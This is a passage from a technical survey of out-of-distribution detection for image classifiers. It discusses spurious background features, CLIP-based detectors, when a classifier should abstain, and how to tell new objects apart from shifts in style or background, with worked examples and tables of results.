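| Mahalanobis | features | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Gram | features | 58.3% | 0.7% |

Zhang and Ranganath's explanation is that the features describe the background as well as the object. Suppose a network has ten independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Eight describe the background and two describe the object. A distance score adds up the squared deviations from the class average. For pictures of known objects, the score averages 10 and is below 18.3 in 95% of cases.

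A house number that deviates by 2 on every feature scores 10 × 4 = 40, so the detector flags it. A lake without a bird deviates by 2 only on the two object features, which add 8 to its score. Its ordinary background features add about 8 more, so the total is about 16 and the detector accepts it. If the score used only the two object features, the lake would score 8, above the new threshold of 6.0, and the detector would flag it.

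In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) report far better results on Waterbirds. With features from a pretrained ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of only 4.8%. They found that training the network further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for scores computed from the features. Part of the difficulty that Ming and colleagues measured may therefore come from training on Waterbirds rather than from the pictures.

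Their own method, SPROD, represents each class by several average feature vectors instead of one:

- It averages the features of each class and assigns every training picture to the class with the closest average.
- Within each class, it separates the correctly classified pictures from the misclassified ones, and groups the latter by the wrong class they were closest to. Waterbirds on land, for example, may end up in a group of their own.
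- It computes an average for each group, moves each picture to the closest group in its class, and computes the averages again.
- It scores a new picture by its distance to the closest group average.

SPROD needs no background labels. Waterbirds on land are now probably close to an average of their own, so the threshold can be stricter without rejecting them.

The table compares AUROCs on five datasets.

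| Known classes | Unknown pictures | MSP | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land or water without a bird | 62.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CelebA hair colours | bald men | 46.0% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| city and country cars | the usual surroundings without the car | 38.5% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| 24 kinds of animal | two other kinds of animal | 79.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | a typical accompaniment without the object | 83.1% | 77.4% | 85.3% |

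The animal test is closest to the boat on the lake, because it uses photographs of real unknown objects on backgrounds that also occur in training. SPROD beat MSP by only 2.4 points on this test and still had an FPR95 of 70.1%. The unknown animals may also resemble the known ones, so the background may not be the only difficulty. But a method that works on empty lakes clearly does not work as well on every unknown object on a familiar background.

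### Training against the background

Ming and colleagues tried five training methods designed to make a classifier work equally well in different environments. Group DRO, which greatly improves accuracy on known birds in unusual places, did best. But it lowered the FPR95 for spurious inputs only from 74.2% to 70.8%, a small change given the variation between runs.

Zhang and Ranganath suggest that the choice of groups may explain this. Ming and colleagues describe groups defined by bird and background together, but Zhang and Ranganath say the software library used for most of these methods only allows groups defined by background. Giving more weight to all the pictures with water makes water more common but leaves waterbirds at 70% of the birds on water.

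Their own method changes that percentage. It weights each training picture by

weight = P(label) / P(label | background)

When the two classes are equally common and 70% of birds appear on their usual background, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71, and a landbird on water gets 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67. Among 100 birds on water, the 70 waterbirds and the 30 landbirds each have a total weight of 50, so water no longer predicts the label. This weighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 82.1% to 86.9%.

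More reweighting is unlikely to solve the problem. In the 50% version of Waterbirds, the background already does not predict the label, and Ming and colleagues still measured an AUROC of 88.5% and an FPR95 of 59.9%. The two studies' figures are only roughly comparable, since Zhang and Ranganath found that results on Waterbirds depend on the random seed used to generate the dataset.

For scores computed from the features, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty when a second model can predict the background from the network's features and the label. In the example with ten features, this would ideally remove the eight that describe the background. The penalty generally improved the Mahalanobis score, but not on the coloured digits. On CelebA, the results were too variable to be conclusive when the correlation was strongest. The penalty removed some, but not all, of the background information from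 the features.

The method requires a lot of computation because it updates the second model after every training step. Engineers also have to know in advance which feature is misleading, but they don't have to label it by hand. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each picture instead of a background label worked about as well.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for misleading features in ImageNet. They split each class's logit into a sum of components and searched for components that responded mainly to something other than the object. After about 13 hours of initial human labelling, they found 322 such components in 233 of the 1,000 classes. One component of "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders, and several ImageNet classifiers label photographs of feeders with no bird as "hummingbird". The last row of the table above uses pictures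 of this kind.

Only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures clearly show a feeder. But hummingbird feeders appear in no other class, so in training a feeder always meant "hummingbird". A background can therefore be misleading even if it is unusual for the class, as long as it is even rarer in other classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues correct the classifier without retraining it by removing the positive contribution of each such component. If a feeder contributes 5 to a "hummingbird" logit of 9, the corrected logit is 4. They report almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the correction covers only features that someone has already identified.

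*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead uses background features from the training pictures as examples of unknown inputs during training. This suits the problem because it teaches the classifier that a background alone belongs to no class. However, the reported gains are on standard benchmarks, most of which are non-spurious, according to Ming and colleagues.

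### Vision-language models

Some recent detectors apply the same idea to CLIP. They leave most of the model unchanged and use a few labelled pictures per class to adjust the phrases that represent the classes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* that grass behind another object often raises the probability of "dog", because dogs often appear on grass.

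Li and colleagues build on earlier methods that divide each training picture into patches. A patch counts as background if the picture's correct class is not among the classes that best match the patch. Training then makes the class probabilities for background patches as even as possible. Earlier methods treated all these patches alike, but Li and colleagues give more weight to those more strongly connected to the whole picture, as measured by CLIP's internal attention values. They report that this significantly improves existing detectors.

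The method's weak point is how it sorts patches into object and background. If CLIP strongly associates grass with dogs, it may rank "dog" high for a patch of grass, and the method will treat the grass as part of the dog. It would then fail to suppress the most misleading backgrounds. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also identifies errors in separating the background as a weakness of earlier methods, and proposes a different way to extract the background.

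CLIP can do well on Waterbirds without training on it. Zohrabi and colleagues cite an AUROC of 98.4% for CLIP with the MCM score. But they argue that this result is not a full test of the problem, because without that training CLIP did not learn the dataset's correlation between birds and backgrounds. CLIP's own training pictures may contain other correlations, which Waterbirds does not test.

*From What to How* (2025) looked for such correlations and compared CLIP with conventional classifiers on pictures that show a misleading feature without the object, including some that Neuhaus and colleagues found. CLIP was more robust to these pictures, and larger versions did better. But it did much worse when a class name was ambiguous or when the picture contained text. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, so a bird detector could accept a construction crane against any background.

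## Whether to answer or to abstain

A system that abstains gives no label and passes the image to a person or a safe fallback. Researchers disagree about when it should abstain. Some want a detector to flag only new objects, and others want it to flag every image that the classifier gets wrong. A third group also wants a warning when conditions have changed, even if the labels are still right.

### A stream of 1,000 pictures

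Suppose a classifier receives 800 ordinary photographs, 150 sketches of known objects and 50 photographs of new objects. Its detector flags 5% of the ordinary photographs, 60% of the sketches and 40% of the new objects. The rate is higher for sketches because many detectors respond more strongly to a new style than to a new object. Suppose also that the classifier is right on 90% of the ordinary photographs and 70% of the sketches, whether or not the detector flags them.

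| Pictures | Number | Flagged | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 800 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Sketches of known objects | 150 | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| New objects | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 99 | 51 |

Only 20 of the 150 alarms are for new objects. The detector withholds 99 correct answers, 63 of them on sketches, and 51 wrong ones. A real detector would probably do somewhat better, since most scores tend to be lower when the classifier is wrong.

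### Flagging only new objects

Ahmed and Courville, who want an object recognizer to flag only new objects, would count the 90 alarms on sketches as mistakes. One of their examples is iNaturalist, an online tool that identifies species in naturalists' photographs. When a photograph may show a new species, the tool should request expert help instead of naming a known one.

Some researchers assume that new objects are rare and that catching them matters more than avoiding false alarms, so they measure detectors by *average precision* instead of AUROC, which doesn't account for how rare new objects are. Suppose a detector ranks three pictures from most to least suspicious, and the first and third show new objects while the second is an ordinary photograph. Precision is 1 at the first new object, because every picture so far shows a new object, and 2/3 at the second, because two of the three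 do. The average precision is the mean of these two values, about 83%.

*Full-spectrum* detection is a test based on this position. It counts both ordinary photographs and covariate-shifted pictures of known objects as in-distribution, and the detector has to separate them from new objects. Guglielmo and Masana reported full-spectrum results for ImageNet in 2026. The table compares the average AUROC over five sets of new objects in the standard and full-spectrum tests. It also gives the full-spectrum result for one near set and one far set. ASH-S sets most features to zero and enlarges the rest. Ranked activation shift is Guglielmo and Masana's own method.

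| Score | Standard average | Full-spectrum average | SSB-hard (near) | iNaturalist plants (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 74.0% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 73.6% | 55.3% | 87.9% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 76.3% | 54.7% | 89.2% |
| Ranked activation shift | 86.6% | 70.3% | 51.5% | 82.7% |

Each score fell by 13 to 17 points when the test included covariate-shifted pictures of known objects. On the near set, all four were close to chance. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) scored higher than any of them on that set, at 56.7%, although its full-spectrum average was only 67.7%. SSB-hard contains many known objects, which lowers every score, but NINCO has almost none, and no method exceeded 67.5% on it.

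These results show that current detectors are poor at flagging only new objects. Even a perfect detector of new objects would accept every picture of a known object, including those the classifier mislabels. In the invented stream, it would let through 80 wrong answers on ordinary photographs and 45 on sketches.

Ahmed and Courville propose making the classifier more robust. That is a sensible goal for the next version, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the current version's answer.

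### Flagging whatever the classifier gets wrong

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Averly and Chao define the detector's task as accepting the pictures that the classifier labels correctly and flagging the rest. The detector should therefore flag every picture of a new kind of object, but only the sketches and ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. The right decision about a sketch can therefore depend on the classifier.

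Averly and Chao treat two other approaches as special cases. One accepts every picture of a known object, which makes sense if the classifier labels all of them correctly. The other flags every covariate-shifted picture, which makes sense if the classifier is always right on ordinary pictures and always wrong on shifted ones. Real classifiers are somewhere between these two extremes.

The usual threshold accepts 95% of all ordinary photographs, but it can instead be set to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* ones. For example, a classifier might be right on 760 of 1,000 ordinary photographs. The usual threshold rejects the 50 with the lowest scores. If 40 of those are errors, it rejects only 10 of the 760 correctly classified photographs. The alternative threshold can rise until it rejects 38 of the 760, so it also rejects more photographs of new objects.

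For covariate-shifted pictures, Averly and Chao report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the invented stream, the detector accepts 60 sketches, and the classifier is right on 42 of them, so precision is 70%. The classifier is right on 105 sketches in all, so recall is 42/105, or 40%. The F1 score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.4 / 1.1, or about 51%.

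Averly and Chao found that MSP often beat more advanced scores at catching misclassified pictures, both ordinary and shifted. They also found that a more robust classifier's errors on shifted pictures are easier to detect. Training on more varied pictures could therefore reduce errors and make the remaining ones easier to catch.

### How one score can fail one test and pass another

Yang and colleagues call the two tasks *new-class detection* and *failure detection*, and tested the same scores on both. In each row of the table, the detector receives a mixture of known objects and the new objects in ImageNet-OOD. It should accept all the known objects in new-class detection, but only those the classifier labels correctly in failure detection. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 13 networks.

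| Known objects shown in | MSP, new classes | MSP, failures | Energy, new classes | Energy, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary photographs | 79.8% | 86.9% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| corrupted photographs | 55.5% | 80.8% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| renditions (ImageNet-R) | 48.0% | 76.1% | 38.9% | 66.4% |
| sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 46.4% | 76.8% | 39.9% | 70.9% |

On renditions, MSP is slightly worse than chance at new-class detection but fairly good at failure detection. The two tests use the same pictures and scores, and differ only in how they group misclassified renditions, which should be accepted in new-class detection but flagged in failure detection.

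The same scores can give very different AUROCs for new-class detection and failure detection. Suppose two correctly classified sketches score 0.9 and 0.7, three misclassified sketches score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and two new objects score 0.6 and 0.4. New-class detection compares each sketch with each new object. The sketch scores higher in four of the ten pairs, all involving the correctly classified sketches, so the AUROC is 40%. Failure detection compares each correctly classified sketch with each of the other five pictures. The correctly classified sketch scores higher in all ten pairs, so the AUROC is 100%.

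The same regrouping helps to explain why, on ordinary photographs, the maximum logit beat MSP by 0.7 points at new-class detection but lost by 2.8 points at failure detection. This difference is surprising because a detector should flag new objects in both tests. Yang and colleagues compared how the two scores ranked each group of pictures and found that they ranked the new objects almost identically. The maximum logit's advantage came from giving higher ranks to ordinary photographs that the classifier had misclassified, which helps at new-class detection but hurts at failure detection.

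A likely reason is that many errors involve similar classes. Suppose a photograph of a sea lion gives a logit of 12 for "seal" and 11.8 for "sea lion", with all other logits far lower. The high maximum logit correctly suggests that the picture shows something familiar, while the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of only 55% correctly suggests that the label is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

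Failure detection matches what most users of a classifier want to know, but it gives the same flag to a new object, a misread sketch and an ordinary mistake. In the invented stream, a perfect failure detector flags 175 pictures, of which only 50 show new objects. A biologist looking for new species would have to sort through the other 125. Yang and colleagues point out that new-class detection is still relevant for systems that keep learning after deployment, which must determine when to add a class.

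Failure detection also does not depend on why an answer is correct. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them correctly labels every cow in a pasture, so a perfect failure detector would never flag those pictures. The weakness would show only when a cow appeared elsewhere.

### Weighing wrong answers against lost ones

Wang and colleagues propose *outlier-aware accuracy*, which credits both right answers and useful flags. At a given threshold, it adds the number of accepted pictures with the right label to the number of flagged OOD pictures that the classifier would have mislabelled, then divides by the number of test pictures. A flagged sketch adds nothing to the score if the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

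The table applies the measure to the invented stream.

| Detector | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Flagged | Outlier-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 825 | 175 | 0 | 82.5% |
| The detector in the example | 726 | 124 | 150 | 77.3% |
| Perfect at finding new objects | 825 | 125 | 50 | 87.5% |
| Perfect at finding errors | 825 | 0 | 175 | 92.0% |

By this measure, the detector in the example is worse than no detector. The perfect failure detector doesn't reach 100% because flagging the 80 ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong doesn't raise the score.

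Wang and colleagues also average the measure over all thresholds. With a conventionally trained network, the average was 66.1% for MSP, 65.8% for the maximum logit and 65.5% for energy. These differences are too small to rank the scores, but the maximum logit's six-point lead over MSP at detecting renditions did not appear here. The average includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags nearly everything. Wang and colleagues found the best balance at an intermediate threshold.

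Outlier-aware accuracy gives equal weight to a wrong answer and a lost right answer, which is often unrealistic. The detector in the example stops 51 wrong answers and loses 99 right ones, so it is worth using if a wrong answer is more than 99/51, or about 1.9, times as bad as a lost right one. That could easily be true of a missed tumour but probably not of a mislabelled holiday photograph.

The same reasoning gives a rule for each kind of picture. Let p be the chance that the classifier is right, and let c be the cost of a wrong answer divided by the cost of withholding a right one. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and abstaining has an expected cost of p. Abstaining is therefore better when

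c > p / (1 − p)

For the sketches in the stream, p is 0.7, so the system should abstain if a wrong answer is more than 2.3 times as bad as losing a right one. For ordinary photographs, p is 0.9 and the threshold is 9 times. For new objects, p is zero, so abstaining is better whenever a wrong answer does any harm.

This rule supports Averly and Chao's view that the right decision depends on the classifier. The ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet was right on 36.1% of ImageNet-R, which gives a limit of about 0.6, so it should abstain on a typical rendition even if a wrong answer is no worse than missing a right one. The ResNeXt-101 first trained on Instagram pictures was right on 75.8%, which raises the limit to about 3.1, so it should answer on the same renditions in many situations where the ResNet-50 should abstain.

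A system has to estimate p for each picture. MSP is a natural estimate because it is already a probability, but it is often too high on unfamiliar pictures, so a limit based on it would let the system answer some pictures it should abstain on.

### Reporting that conditions have changed

Wang and colleagues argue for detecting covariate shift as well as new objects. In their example of a car at night, the classes are familiar, but a vision system is likely to perform worse after dark.

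Safety engineers have a further reason to want the warning. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe how engineers specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system should work. Before deployment, they assemble evidence that the system is acceptably safe in those conditions. If the fog is thicker than they planned for, that evidence no longer applies, even if the system's next answer is right.

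Hodge and colleagues also distinguish between leaving this domain and meeting a gap in the system's knowledge. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain. A European sign is inside it, but the classifier may not have learned it, either because the sign is rare and the training set has too few examples or because of how the engineers trained the classifier. The classifier can make the same error in all three cases, but only the Chinese sign shows that the car is somewhere it hasn't been tested for.

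A warning that conditions have changed can draw on many pictures, which makes it more reliable than a decision about one picture. The detector in the hypothetical stream flags 5% of ordinary photographs, so in 1,000 independent ones it would raise about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 7. The stream's 150 alarms are more than 14 standard deviations above that, so something has clearly changed. For video, this calculation would overstate the evidence, because consecutive frames are similar and therefore not independent.

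The number of alarms doesn't show what has changed in the inputs. Sketches caused most of the extra alarms, but a large number of new objects could have produced the same total. If every alarm also stopped the system from answering, it would withhold 99 right answers. A system can avoid this by reporting alarms separately from labels, so that it labels the sketch as a cow and also reports that it is receiving unusual pictures.

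An OOD detector also checks the operational domain only indirectly. A sunny road in a country where nobody has tested the car may look just like the training images, in which case the detector would not flag it.

### Making a detector ignore style

A user who wants to flag only new objects could try to remove information about style before computing a score. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, do this with a method called Stylist. It needs training pictures from several *environments*, such as photographs, paintings and clip art, and works in three steps:

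- For each feature of a pretrained network, it compares the distribution of values in every pair of environments.
- It ranks the features by their average difference between environments.
- It removes the features that differ most and runs an ordinary detector on the rest.

The difference is the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far values have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 on photographs and 4, 5 and 6 on paintings. Each value has to move by 3, so the distance is 3. If another feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 on photographs and 1, 2 and 4 on paintings, the distance is only 1/3. Stylist would remove the first feature before the second, because the first mostly reflects the medium.

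The table gives the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector with and without Stylist. In every test, the known objects also appear in an environment absent from training.

| Test | New environment | ResNet-18, all features | ResNet-18, Stylist | BLIP-2, all features | BLIP-2, Stylist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOShift95 | landscapes behind pasted objects | 79.8% | 85.1% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| fMoW | satellite pictures of Australia | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.6% | 59.1% |
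| DomainNet | sketches and doodles | 50.6% | 50.8% | 65.1% | 65.8% |

Stylist helped most when the background changed and hardly helped when the medium changed. With ResNet-18, the detector was close to chance on DomainNet even after feature selection. Smeu and colleagues say their method needs features that distinguish new objects from known ones, and ResNet-18 may have too few of these for sketches. On DomainNet, switching to BLIP-2 raised the AUROC by 14.5 points, far more than feature selection did.

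The reported gains are also somewhat optimistic. Smeu and colleagues tried removing different numbers of features, including none, and reported the best result, so the method could not score below the original. A user without labelled examples of new objects wouldn't know how many features to remove.

Ahmed and Courville tried to improve the features a network learns by training it both to classify each picture and to predict how far the picture had been rotated. Recognizing which way up a dog is requires some knowledge of its shape, so the extra task discourages reliance on fur alone. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, classification accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.0%, and they report that detection of new objects also improved.

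### Naming the kind of shift

A detector could report whether the object or the style is new, instead of ignoring style. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that one score per picture is not enough for this. If a sketch of a cow and a photograph of a fur seal both have an energy score of 7, a detector can't tell them apart by that score alone.

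They prove more generally that if different pictures can have the same score, then there are two different distributions of pictures that produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no test based only on the score can distinguish them. The proof makes some pictures more common and others with the same score less common, which changes the distribution of pictures but not the distribution of scores.

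The theorem doesn't show that sketches and new objects are such a pair. The same argument works for a list of several scores if different pictures can share the same list. The case for using more than one score therefore depends on experiments.

DISC uses a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures like those in its training set. DISC adds noise to a new picture at several strengths and uses the model to remove it each time. It then compares the noisy and cleaned versions by several measures, including differences in individual pixels, overall structure, texture and fine detail. For example, six measures at ten noise levels would give 60 numbers. A small classifier can learn to identify the source of a picture from these numbers.

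Jaziri and colleagues tested whether the list could be used to identify which of several test sets a picture came from. For CIFAR-10, the sets included flipped photographs, photographs with blacked-out pixels, butterflies and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, they included corrupted photographs, new objects from ImageNet-O and the handwritten digits. Guessing would be correct at most about 20% of the time.

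| Information about each picture | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| Ten standard scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ten standard scores together did about as well as DISC, which suggests that much of the gain there comes from using more than one number. On ImageNet, DISC was far better. But a method that can tell test sets apart may not be able to tell a new object from a new style, since handwritten digits, for example, differ from photographs in both respects. The small classifier also had labelled examples from every set, so it might do much worse on a kind of picture it had never seen. DISC takes more computation than a standard score because the diffusion model has to process each picture several times.

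Jaziri and colleagues raise a more basic objection to scores from an ordinary classifier, which learns to separate the known classes, not to detect whether a picture resembles the training set. A blurry picture of a known animal can get similar scores for two classes, while an unknown animal can get a high score for one of them. They also cite *Out-of-distribution detection methods answer the wrong questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) on changes that learned features can miss. If a network learns to ignore texture, distances between its features may not reveal a change of texture.

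Uncertainty between known classes is useful evidence for failure detection, which is consistent with the good results of maximum softmax probability (MSP) on that task. It is weaker evidence about whether an object is new, and it can't identify the cause of an unusual score.

### Choosing a remedy

The cause matters because each kind of shift calls for different training pictures.

| What is new | Pictures to add | Label |
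|---|---|---|
| Object | examples of the new object | a new class |
| Background | known objects in more varied places | the existing class |
| Style | known objects in more varied media | the existing class |

Confusing semantic out-of-distribution inputs with contextual or stylistic ones can make the classifier worse. If engineers add fur seals to the "sea lion" class as unusual examples, they teach the classifier a wrong answer. If they create a class called "sketch", the classifier can no longer label a sketch of a cow "cow".

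The earlier results on fur seals, altered COCO pictures and CLIP's training drawings support each remedy to some extent. None of them clearly replaces the others, since a network trained on more backgrounds can still lack a class it needs, and adding that class wouldn't train it to recognize sketches.

Automatic methods can't yet reliably choose between them, but people can usually tell the difference by looking. In the invented stream, someone who checked the 150 flagged pictures would find 90 sketches, 20 new objects and 40 ordinary photographs. The new objects could become the first examples of new classes. The sketches would show that the training set needs more drawings, but the person would have to check the classifier's answers to see how urgently.

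A camera-trap project could need all three remedies. Ahmed and Courville suggest that such a system should alert caretakers to an invasive species. The classifier would need a new class to recognize that species in future. If the system started missing coyotes after someone moved a camera, the engineers would need pictures of known animals from more locations. If the errors began when a camera switched from a white flash to infrared, they would need infrared pictures of the same animals.
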